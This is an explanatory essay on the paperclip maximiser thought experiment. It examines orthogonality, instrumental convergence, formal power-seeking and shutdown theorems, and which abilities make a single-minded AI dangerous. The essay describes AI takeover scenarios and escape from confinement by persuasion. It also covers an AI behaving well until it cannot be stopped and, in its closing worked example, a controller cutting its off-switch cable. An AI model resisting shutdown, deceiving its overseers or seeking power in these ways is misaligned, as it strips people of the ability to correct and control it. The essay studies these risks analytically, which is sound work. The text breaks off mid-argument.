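# The Paperclip Maximiser: How Capable Would a Single-Minded AI Have to Be to Be Dangerous?

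## What the paperclip maximiser is and what it assumes

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It destroys humanity because people and everything they need to live are made of material it could turn into paperclips. Philosophers and AI researchers use the thought experiment to argue that a machine could kill people without hating them, and journalists use it as their standard example of AI risk. Most retellings start with an AI of almost unlimited ability, so they don't address how capable an AI would have to be before people had reason to fear it.

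### Bostrom's version and its origins

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the paperclip example twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short conference paper from 2003. He first uses it to argue that artificial minds need not have human motives. One might willingly serve humanity, while another might have a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and would resist any attempt to alter it. A few pages later he explains how such a machine might come about. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing its goal system, and the machine starts turning first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom does not describe the steps in between, such as how the machine gets out of the building.

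Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. He expects such a machine to quickly develop molecular manufacturing (building things molecule by molecule) and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power. He thinks it could kill its rivals, win them over or block them. Even if it were confined to an isolated computer and could communicate only by text, it might persuade its handlers to release it. He also argues that it would keep its goal, for a reason he calls elementary. An agent that wants X has no reason to become one that wants Y if it sees that the change would make X less likely.

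Bostrom may not have been the first to use paperclips as the example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, mentioned an AI devoted to making endless paperclips on the Extropians mailing list in March 2003, some months before Bostrom presented his paper. Yudkowsky believes he posted a fuller version even earlier, though nobody seems to have found it. The two men knew each other's work (Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky twice), so it probably can't be settled who had the idea first. Their own community's reference pages differ on this. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* credits Bostrom, while a later version of the same entry, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* by Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, credits Yudkowsky.

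The new title comes from a disagreement about what the story was meant to show. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's podcast transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), Yudkowsky complains that the idea "got a little bit distorted" as people passed it on. He had been answering someone who felt that whatever minds smarter than ours made of the future would be worthwhile. He replied that such a mind might end up with a "randomly rolled utility function" (a utility function is the rule by which an agent scores outcomes), and that a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip might happen to score highest. Nobody asks for paperclips in that version, whereas in the popular one somebody does and gets far too many. Yudkowsky thinks no serious laboratory would be foolish enough to give that order. He is concerned with the difficulty of getting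 any chosen goal into a machine and keeping it there.

Multicore and colleagues describe the popular reading as a failure of outer alignment, in which people give the AI the wrong goal. They describe Yudkowsky's as a failure of inner alignment, in which people give the AI one goal and its internal processes converge on another. Bostrom's version, in which programmers make a mistake in the goal system, is closer to the popular reading. The difference matters little for the question of capability, because both Bostrom and Yudkowsky assume a machine far cleverer than any person.

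### What the story stipulates

The story assumes that the machine has a single final goal, that no amount of what it pursues is ever enough, and that it is superintelligent from the start.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a paper on the relation between intelligence and motivation, calls this an ultimate objective. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps achieve a final goal. The paperclip maximiser wants steel wire instrumentally, and according to the thesis of instrumental convergence, it would share some other instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, with agents that care nothing for paperclips. Having only one final goal matters because the maximiser has nothing to weigh against making paperclips, whereas a human factory manager also wants to stay out of prison and get home for dinner.

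The absence of any limit has a precise form. For Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, the agent's utility is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Written out, if clip *i* exists for *t*ᵢ seconds, then

U = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + …

with one term for every clip that ever exists. The billionth clip adds as much as the first did, provided it lasts as long, so the agent never reaches a point where another clip is not worth having. Offered two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, it always takes the one it expects to yield more. An agent of this kind, which always prefers more of one quantity and never counts any amount as enough, is a maximiser.

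That definition requires no intelligence beyond the ability to compare actions. Yudkowsky allows that the agent may be a "bounded maximizer", with limits on what it can know and compute, without any change to the key ideas. A bounded maximiser picks the best of the actions it has thought of, and one with little intelligence will have thought of few. Superintelligence is therefore a separate assumption, and the argument that a paperclip maximiser would end the world depends mostly on it. Without that assumption, each step (inventing the technology, escaping confinement, overcoming resistance) needs its own argument.

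Bostrom's 2003 paper excludes the chess computer Deep Blue as too narrow to count as superintelligent. It grants that superintelligences confined to one domain are "also worth exploring", and says it has space for only a cartoonish sketch. People who repeat the story tend to omit these caveats. O'Connell (2026), who doubts the whole idea, describes a "superintelligent AI in the service of a stationery company" in an Irish newspaper essay, *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us all*. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, a critical piece about the version in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a "massively powerful, self-reinforcing AI". Neither piece considers what a merely competent AI would do, though neither needed to for its purposes.

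A few versions start with less capability. The 2017 browser game described in Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* puts the player in charge of a small business, which sells clips to pay for upgrades until production largely runs itself. The LessWrong Wiki entry considers a maximiser of roughly human intelligence, which might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or start manufacturing them. In that version, catastrophe comes only after an intelligence explosion, in which the machine keeps improving its own intelligence because greater intelligence lets it make more clips. Multicore and colleagues keep the explosion but add another route. If society has already handed much of its running to automated systems, the first borderline general AI might take over the rest by "some relatively narrow-domain trick". The danger would then depend partly on how much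 society had already automated, but they give this idea only two sentences and no mechanism, so it is a suggestion at most.

Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) argues that thought experiments like Bostrom's tell us less about AI than about our own intuitions and fears. That seems too harsh as a general verdict, since the story makes a real point about goals, but it is about right on capability. A story that assumes the machine has unlimited ability cannot be evidence about how much ability the disaster would take.

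### Why a clever machine might want something stupid

The assumption about goals is called the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that intelligence and final goals are independent, so almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He deliberately keeps the definition narrow so that even a philosopher who believes a fully rational being would see paperclips as pointless can accept the thesis. She need only agree that a being could lack that insight and still be superb at working out how to get what it wants. Bostrom claims only that such combinations are logically possible, not that anyone could easily build a superintelligence with a goal of their choosing.

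In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky argues that an agent could want paperclips for their own sake without any flaw in its reasoning. He imagines a visitor from another dimension offering our civilisation a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would find ways to make enormous numbers of them, and would also keep harvesting food and funding research, because starving or ignorant people make fewer clips. An agent that valued the clips themselves could ask the same practical questions and get the same answers. Yudkowsky agrees that people's values change as they grow wiser, but says humans are not the kind of agent he is describing.

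He also notices that people doubt the story for different reasons. Those who respect intelligence can imagine a very powerful machine but cannot see why it would bother with paperclips. Others think of computers as lifeless things that do what they are told, so they readily believe the paperclips but find the power hard to believe. Harris offers the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson as an example of the second group. If the AI made too many paperclips, Tyson would unplug it or shoot it with a shotgun.

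Orthogonality answers doubts about the goal, but Tyson's doubt is about capability. If anything, it makes his question more pressing, because "almost any level of intelligence" includes low ones. Bostrom does add caveats that a very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complex motivations, and that a system may need some processing power before it can properly be said to have a goal. But a preference for more paperclips is about as simple as a motivation can be, so dim maximisers are possible. Below them are mechanisms to which the word "wanting" hardly applies. The broader term single-minded optimiser covers all of these, because it means any process that pushes one measure up and gives no weight to anything else, whether or not it plans. One example is a feedback loop that turns up a motor for as long as the clip count keeps rising.

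### Dangerous in what sense?

How much damage an optimiser can do depends on its capability and its reach, which are easily confused. Capability is what a system can work out and carry out by its own abilities. Reach is what people have connected it to or authorised it to control, however capable it is. Clark illustrates the difference in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*. He calls a chatbot that drags a conversation out for a few turns too many a trivial case of misalignment, but considers the problem far from trivial when a system has access to money, networks or weapons.

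Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports the view of researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, that AI could not at present bring about the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if AI models became part of the decision chain or gained unauthorised access to it. A model would have to be capable to break in, but a government could give even a quite mediocre model a place in the decision chain.

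"Dangerous" can mean at least three things. The first is local harm, such as an injury, a fire or a ruined firm. The second is large but recoverable harm, which may hurt or impoverish many people but leaves a society able to stop the cause and rebuild. The third is existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The paperclip story is about existential catastrophe, whereas people who call a machine dangerous in everyday talk nearly always mean local harm.

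With these terms in hand, the common view about weak and strong maximisers comes apart into two claims:

(a) A single-minded optimiser is a serious threat only if it has substantial planning and strategic ability.

(b) Less capable optimisers are therefore a lesser concern.

A LessWrong forum post, *the flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, comes close to (b) when it says that modern AI models do not deceive their trainers in the wild "because they're simply too stupid". The reasoning is natural, whether or not that description still fits current models. But even if (a) is true, (b) follows only for someone concerned with the worst that a single system could do. Someone concerned with expected harm will also want to know how many weak optimisers are running, how often they go wrong and how much reach people give them. All three could well be higher for weak systems than for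 strong ones, because weak systems are cheap and look harmless.

The trouble with (a) is the phrase "serious threat", as an imaginary factory shows. A controller runs the production line and, at first, has no ability to plan. It adjusts the settings, monitors the clip counter and keeps any change that raises the count. If the safety guards and the cooling cycle slow the line, and the controller can change those settings, it will end up running the line without them. Eventually a press overheats or somebody loses a hand. The controller does not predict this, or that the manager will then shut it down.

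Now suppose that it can plan, choosing actions by predicting their consequences and working back from its goal, but that it understands only the business. It can predict prices, supplies and delivery times well, and the owners have given it the company account and the authority to sign contracts. It might buy up all the wire in the region, spend the wage fund on more presses and bankrupt the firm and several of its suppliers. Thousands of people could lose their jobs. But it doesn't know that it is an AI its owners might want to stop, so it takes no precautions, and the bank can end the buying by freezing the account.

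Finally, the controller could also have strategic awareness. It would know that it is an AI, that people can switch it off, and that power over people and resources would mean more clips. It could foresee that its account would be frozen if it misbehaved, so it might run the factory exactly as its owners wanted for years, until nobody could stop it. If it were also capable enough, the ending Bostrom describes would become possible.

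If a lost hand counts as a serious threat, the controller with no ability to plan is already a counterexample to (a). If the phrase means large but recoverable harm, the business planner can cause that without strategic awareness, and so could the crude controller if it had more reach, say by running the valves of a chemical works or ten thousand factories at once. (a) seems plausible only if "serious threat" means existential catastrophe, because a permanent loss of control seems to require something that can stop people from recovering, and the two weaker controllers cannot even stop a manager or a bank. But this assumes that somebody can still intervene. A crude optimiser whose output was wired to something irreversible, like the nuclear decision chain in the RAND example, would not have to outwit anybody. The strategist, by contrast, has plenty of capability but hardly any reach if its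 owners have sealed it in a box with one text channel. The danger then depends on whether it can use its capability to gain reach, which Bostrom thought it might do by persuasion alone.

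## Why different goals would lead to the same dangerous steps

A paperclip maximiser that is very capable but has little reach becomes dangerous only if it tries to get more reach, and an instruction to make paperclips doesn't mention money, computers or power. The usual explanation of why it would want them anyway goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. He argues that even a chess-playing robot, unless its designers take great care, will resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anybody's safety. The designers don't have to program any of this, because a robot that wants to win at chess can't win while it is off, and more computers would let it look further ahead.

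Omohundro calls these tendencies "basic AI drives". Bostrom, who refined the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, thinks the word "drive" is unhelpful because it suggests an urge. Most people have a good reason to file a tax return whatever else they want, but nobody would call that a drive. Bostrom claims only that a few intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them.

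Omohundro limits his claim to "sufficiently advanced" systems and Bostrom limits his to agents with "a sufficient level of intelligence", but neither says how much is sufficient. They can't just mean skill at the task. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it searched only chess positions, so its search could not include ways to stop its operators from switching it off.

It is easier to see where ability comes in if we break the argument into premises:

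1. The agent has a final goal, and its success depends on what happens some way into the future.
2. Survival, an unchanged goal, greater intelligence and more resources would each make success more likely. *Capability enters here, because resources are worth little to an agent that cannot use them.*
3. The agent recognises this. *Capability enters here, and Bostrom expects recognition to become more likely as intelligence rises.*
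4. The agent does better by pursuing these things than by leaving them alone, once it has counted the costs, the risks and anything else it values. *Capability enters here, because an abler agent fails less often.*
5. It pursues them so far that success would permanently take control of the future away from people. *This depends mostly on the goal, but capability enters too, because the agent needs technology that makes so much worth having.*
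6. People try to stop it and fail. *Capability enters here, along with reach.*

If all six hold, the agent takes power from humans. The first requires only the little ability an agent needs to have a goal. The other five require more, but not necessarily the same ability, so there may be no single level that counts as "sufficient". For example, an agent could see that money would help it without knowing how to get any.

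### Survival, goals, intelligence and resources

An agent can have a reason to survive without valuing its life. If a paperclip maximiser predicts that the universe will contain fewer clips once it is gone, it has a reason to keep itself running. It would lose that reason if a better clip-making machine were ready to replace it. Bostrom adds that software that can copy itself needn't care about any particular copy, so the survival of its goal matters more to it.

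Bostrom's argument that an agent would keep its goal applies only to final goals, so a maximiser would switch from steel wire to aluminium at once if aluminium turned out to be cheaper. He also lists exceptions for final goals. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they would make deals with it. It might change its goal because somebody else wants it to, or because it already wants to become a different sort of agent. It might also discard part of its goal if storing that part would use more resources than it is likely to be worth. I expect this last exception to matter most in a machine short of memory.

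Greater intelligence improves an agent's decisions, but it takes time and computing power. Bostrom cites the sea squirt as an animal that gives up intelligence it no longer needs. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself and digests part of its own brain. An agent with access to reliable experts may also not need much intelligence of its own. Bostrom expects an agent to value self-improvement very highly in the special case where its goals are more or less unlimited and it has a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. An agent nowhere near that position would presumably weigh the benefits of an upgrade against the resources it requires.

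Whether an agent would seek more resources depends even more directly on its ability. Bostrom's superintelligence could launch one self-copying spacecraft whose descendants would colonise much of the universe. With so little effort required, even a tiny benefit would justify taking more. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could go on collecting material indefinitely, because it could always build another instrument to check the count. But Bostrom says that agents without easy ways of acquiring resources or turning them into something useful "may often find it not cost-effective" to spend what they have on getting more, and the same may hold for agents with rivals of similar power. On his account, the resource-seeking that makes the paperclip story frightening is therefore a fairly safe prediction for a superintelligence without rivals, but a poor one for a weak maximiser.

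### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts part of this argument in mathematical form. It models an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to another state, possibly with some randomness. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible. A number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. When γ is near 0, almost only immediate rewards matter, and when it is near 1, distant rewards matter nearly as much.

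They define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward in state *s*, and *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from *s* onwards. E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

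Now compare two states, *s* and *s*′. Suppose that if we swap the names of some states, everything the agent could usefully do from *s*′ becomes something it could do from *s*. In that sense *s* offers at least as many options, and Turner and colleagues prove that

POWER(*s*, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ POWER(*s*′, γ).

The subscript "most" refers to a count over every possible way of reassigning the rewards to the states. For any beliefs about the agent's rewards, at least as many of these reassignments give *s* more power than *s*′ as give it less.

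They get a similar result about shutdown, for an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run. They treat shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. If it could instead settle in other states, then

P(some other ending is best) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(shutdown is best).

Suppose there are three possible endings, shutdown, A and B, and each is assigned a different reward from 5, 3 and 1. Of the six possible assignments, two give the highest reward to shutdown and four give it to A or B. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, including ones that are nothing like the game's real score.

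With a stronger assumption we can put an exact number on this. Suppose that shutdown is one final state and that the agent can reach *n* others by staying on. It cares only about the reward in the state where it ends up. Draw all *n* + 1 rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. A tie has probability zero, so exactly one final state is best, and because we drew every reward in the same way, each state is equally likely to be that one. Therefore

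P(shutdown is best) = 1 / (*n* + 1).

| Final states reachable by staying on (*n*) | Chance that shutdown is best | Chance that staying on is best |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 4 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

If an agent has only one alternative to shutdown, a randomly chosen goal has a one in two chance of giving it a reason to avoid shutdown. With nine alternatives, the chance rises to nine in ten.

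A weak agent can bring about few futures, so it would lose little by being switched off. If *n* measured the agent's ability, the incentive to survive would grow gradually with ability, and most of the growth would come early. Going from one alternative to four raises the chance that staying on is best by 30 percentage points, and the next five alternatives add only 10.

The model doesn't support that reading, because *n* counts the states that the environment makes reachable, whether or not a given agent could work out how to reach them. A beginner and a grandmaster in the same chess position have the same legal continuations. An optimal policy always takes the best one, however hard it is to find. Assuming optimal behaviour therefore means assuming that the agent already has all the ability it could use, so we can't use the model to work out how much ability it needs.

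Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies "are rarely optimal". They relax the assumption of optimality in an appendix and expect their main conclusions to carry over to real systems. They make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

Power in their sense can also be harmless. They point out that a robot crossing a room with a vase in it would tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it removes options. They conjecture, but do not prove, that an agent would gather resources at other agents' expense.

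### What happens to the place where people live

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model resources directly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions and give the agent a score for the final state of each. Actions can use up or produce resources. They call a course of action in a region a "cheap lunch" if it needs some resources at the start but later replaces them, as solar panels eventually generate as much energy as went into making them.

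Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, which we may as well call the place where people live. Let *u* be the best score it can get elsewhere without that region's resources, and *U* the score it could get elsewhere by taking a cheap lunch there. If *U* > *u*, every optimal strategy exploits the region. If the agent does care about the region a little, so that the region's state can change its score by at most Δ*u*, it will still exploit the region whenever

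*U* > *u* + Δ*u*.

A mild preference for leaving people alone therefore protects them only while their resources are worth less than that preference.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its score is the number of 1s, but 1s count for more in some regions than in others, and in one region they count for nothing.

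If there are enough 0s elsewhere at the start, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in the worthless region, or all but one. If two bits were left there, the agent could raise its score by burning one and using the energy to turn a 0 elsewhere into a 1. Giving the region some value doesn't preserve it either, because the agent then turns the region's bits into 1s and burns nearly everything else. In both cases, anyone who lived there and liked the original pattern would lose it.

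An agent that can mine the asteroids might mine the earth as well. This is a reply to people who say a powerful AI would leave us alone because space has so much more to offer. The agent would have reason to spare the earth only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that implausible, given that every square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day.

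But their argument depends on how powerful the agent is. They allow that it might trade with people when trade is the easiest way to get resources, but they think this is a reasonable assumption only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Their proof also covers only what an agent would do if it could work out how. They say the model is unsuitable for predicting when an agent with limited knowledge and computing power would start to behave this way, because literal maximisation requires something close to omniscience.

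### From useful to worth a catastrophe

Both models show what would help an agent achieve its goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that a prediction of disaster needs two stronger claims. The first is that the agent will actually pursue power. The second, which is much stronger, is that it will pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world, for example. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

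I think this is a good objection to the claim that AI systems in general will seek power. It is much weaker against the claim that a paperclip maximiser will, because a maximiser by definition has no scruples about robbing the bank and never has enough clips. It would hold back only if it expected the attempt to leave it with fewer clips. If it lacked the skill to rob the bank, for example, it would probably be caught and stopped from making more. Whether a maximiser pursues power that would help it therefore depends mainly on its ability and circumstances.

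Thorstad also doubts that anyone will end up with such a single-minded system. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everybody tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model can describe the right thing to do without doing it, and under the orthogonality thesis a machine could understand morality perfectly without caring about it.

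His other point, which seems more interesting, is that he expects systems to learn the wrong goal less often as they grow more capable and train in more varied environments. The known cases, such as a system that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they open, often involve very simple systems. If he is right, weak optimisers would be the most likely to have learned a foolish goal, which counts against treating them as the lesser concern.

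He also objects to the shutdown theorem by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely among them but can never leave, and in each it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reassignments of the rewards favour going in. In a small case with *n* final states outside Dreamland and *k* inside, the chance that the best one is inside is *k* / (*k* + *n*). When *n* is 9, a single shutdown state is best 10% of the time, while a Dreamland with 81 states contains the best state 90% of the time.

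If that result is right, there is an easy way to make a dangerous agent harmless. Someone who rejects it will probably say that a sophisticated agent would see that all 81 states are much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with that answer, but accepting it means giving up the idea that we can predict behaviour by counting states, and the theorem's conclusion about shutdown relies on that idea.

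I think the best reply is to agree with him and add that we don't need to count states when we know the goal. A paperclip maximiser would make no paperclips in Dreamland, so it has the same reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid the off switch, however many states Dreamland contains. But the theorem was supposed to apply to agents whose goals we don't know, and in that case Dreamland is a serious problem for it.

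Thorstad uses himself as an example. He could help an old lady across the street, or he could rob, blackmail or murder her. If the values he places on these options were shuffled, most of the results would make him a criminal, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that some reward functions are likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good one. Their count is therefore a reasonable starting point for somebody who knows nothing about how an agent got its goals, but anyone who trains an agent knows something about that.

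### What follows from random desires

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad attacks and asks what follows from it. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He also distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. For example, being a billionaire might be useful to him, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

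A common reply is that a superintelligence could get rich at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says Sia's costs are low has already assumed something about her desires. That answer works for Sia, but we know what the paperclip maximiser wants, so we can count its costs in paperclips.

He proves that, for any two options, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. This is consistent with the shutdown result. In the small case above, shutdown beats any particular alternative exactly half the time, and it does badly only because it has to beat all *n* of them at once.

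Gallow finds three tendencies that hold even when desires are random. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to make choices that allow for more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, technology or resources. The tendency towards more choices can even work against survival, as he shows with a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. More of the possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, because more decisions may follow, so an agent with random desires that commits to a plan in advance will probably pull it.

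A reader of the draft thought Gallow had compared the wrong things. Given two complete plans, each a million steps long, either may be equally likely to be the better one. But if better technology makes every later step more effective, nearly all of the *best* plans might start by improving technology. An observer could then confidently predict the first step without being able to predict the rest. Gallow agrees that an early step which opens up more choices belongs to more plans, but he says that such plans also leave more to chance, and he doesn't know which effect would be stronger in the reader's example.

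I think the reader is right about environments where technology and resources carry over from one task to the next, as they mostly do in ours. But Gallow is right that "more likely than chance" can still be far from "likely", and Christian Tarsney has since argued that power-seeking is easier to predict in agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin objects to an earlier part of the argument. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of its goals, so nobody has a reason to put up an umbrella full of holes to stay dry. Bostrom's conclusion therefore needs the claim that *acting to acquire* extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal a superintelligence might have. Philosophers have explained promotion in terms of probability and in terms of fit between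 an act and a goal, and Sharadin argues that both accounts undermine this claim.

A defender of Bostrom could do without Sharadin's wording. A maximiser ranks its actions by how many clips it expects from each, and we need only that ranking to predict what it will do. Even so, Sharadin's wording makes the role of ability easier to see. Having a steel mill would help almost any maximiser, but trying to seize one helps only a maximiser with a decent chance of succeeding.

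Sharadin also mentions older arguments of the same form with more cheerful conclusions. Immanuel Kant, on a common reading, argues that people have a reason to want a world in which they help one another, because physically and cognitively limited agents will sometimes need help whatever their goals. That reason is weaker for agents with fewer limits, hence the worry that a superintelligence would have little reason to want such a world.

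### Whether a rational agent has to keep its goal

Gallow considers the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) think it doesn't belong there. They accept that an agent fails by its own standards if it has a goal and doesn't take the means the goal requires, but they don't think abandoning a goal is a failure of this kind. A maximiser that stops wanting paperclips at noon may have done everything that goal required until then, and after noon it no longer has the goal.

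The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes a related case in practical reason, in which someone intends to stay in power and believes that this requires intending to kill a rival. On one influential view, reason requires only that this person's intentions and beliefs fit together, and giving up the ambition to stay in power would achieve that just as well as forming the intention to kill.

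In a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a commenter complained that the dispute is about words. The commenter fears machines that have goals incompatible with human values and care about those goals the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Gandhi would presumably have refused a pill that made him want to kill people, without anyone having to convince him that rationality required him to refuse.

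I find this reply convincing for the paperclip maximiser. Before noon it still ranks its options by expected clips, and letting people change its goal is one of those options. If it expects fewer clips from that option, it will choose another. Southan and colleagues may well be right that reason doesn't oblige it to, but whether it will resist depends on how it chooses. They do show that we can't infer resistance from intelligence alone, because an equally intelligent agent that was less committed to its goals would give them up without making any mistake.

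Even a maximiser that cares only about clips has to foresee a change to its goal before it can resist the change. The crude factory controller can't foresee one, so its owners can give it a different target as soon as they notice something is wrong.

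## Which abilities a system needs before it takes those steps

A machine must be able to foresee a change to its goal in order to resist it, but foresight is only one of the abilities people mean when they call a machine highly capable. A system can be excellent at planning without knowing that it is a machine, and another might know that its owners can switch it off but not how to stop them. We therefore need to know which abilities a weak maximiser lacks to judge how dangerous it is.

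### Two lists of abilities

In *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an article for the website Arbital, Yudkowsky calls an AI "sufficiently advanced" once it is clever enough that people have to think about it differently from a robotic car. Different problems start at different levels of intelligence, so he doesn't name a single one. *Advanced agent properties*, a longer companion article on the same site, matches particular abilities to the problems they bring.

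The most basic ability is planning by consequences. An agent that wants an outcome Y estimates P(Y | X), the probability of Y if it takes action X, and picks an X that makes this probability high. According to Arbital, this ability is enough, other things being equal, for the agent to use strategies such as protecting itself or gathering resources, provided they are among the actions it can effectively search. An agent that can search only a narrow range of actions can therefore be very good at planning and never find these strategies.

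A system that can plan across different domains can take a wider range of steps. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a beaver can't study a hive and work out how to build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a machine that escapes from its computer by making its memory chips imitate a mobile phone signal. To think of that, the machine has to connect facts about memory chips, phones and the internet, and realise that people will try to stop it if they notice.

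Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness* defines a strategically aware AI as one that knows that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that the programmers around it are agents it can model, and that the complicated world outside can affect its goals. Its programmers might teach it these facts, or it might be general enough to learn them on its own. It might also start out as a specialist in self-improvement and become general enough later.

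An AI that models its programmers as simple agents with beliefs and goals can already look for ways to keep them from deciding to shut it down. It needs a more realistic model of their psychology to guess which test results they hope to see, or to manipulate them.

The last ability is skill at tasks that confer power. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that can design proteins to order and is a good enough engineer to develop molecular manufacturing from them. He thinks it would have potentially decisive abilities no matter how badly it did at everything else.

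Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists three abilities. A system has *advanced capabilities* if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. It engages in *agentic planning* if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has *strategic awareness* if those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the world around it.

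Carlsmith's argument requires all three abilities because it concerns a single outcome, the disempowerment of more or less everybody. Yudkowsky thinks an AI could be powerful enough to matter in several ways, and he gives no neat set of necessary and sufficient conditions. An AI that was superb at designing proteins but made no plans of its own would therefore have one of the abilities Yudkowsky considers dangerous, though Carlsmith's argument would not cover it.

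The two writers also mean different things by strategic awareness. Yudkowsky's examples are mostly facts about the machine itself, such as "I stop running if my hardware is switched off", whereas Carlsmith's definition is about power. An AI could understand what a president gains from controlling the army without ever applying the idea to itself. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs Carlsmith's condition with situational awareness, which means that an AI knows it is an AI and whether it is still in training. Knowing whether it was still in training would be very useful to a factory controller that meant to behave well only until nobody could stop it.

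Arbital has separate entries on modelling people, while Carlsmith counts persuasion as one of several tasks that confer power. He also allows many smaller systems working together to count as one system with advanced capabilities, so they might meet that condition even if none of them did alone. He notes that the tasks that confer power can change dramatically as society and technology change, so a program that meets the condition in one decade could fail to meet it in another.

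### The off-switch test

Yudkowsky's standard example is an AI that stops people from pressing its off switch. He thinks people probably needn't worry about this until the AI knows that it has an off switch and that pressing it would prevent the AI from achieving its other goals. The AI must also be able to choose plans by their consequences across different domains, since otherwise it could know both facts without acting on them.

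The factory controller shows how much can depend on a single fact. Suppose it can plan, and will make 10,000 clips tonight if it runs until morning. There is a 50% chance that a technician will switch it off before it has made any. The controller also operates a robot arm, which could cut the cable to the switch, but doing so would take a few minutes and cost 100 clips. If its model of the factory leaves out the switch, it compares these predictions:

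- keep pressing wire: 10,000 clips
- cut the cable first: 9,900 clips

It leaves the cable alone. If its model includes the switch, the predictions change:

- keep pressing wire: 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 clips
- cut the cable first: 9,900 clips

Now the controller cuts the cable because it has one more piece of information. It is no better at planning, and its goal is the same. The goal does have to extend far enough into the future. If it covered only the clips made in the next second, the controller would have no reason to spend minutes on the cable, whatever information it had.

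The same test gives quite different results for other systems.

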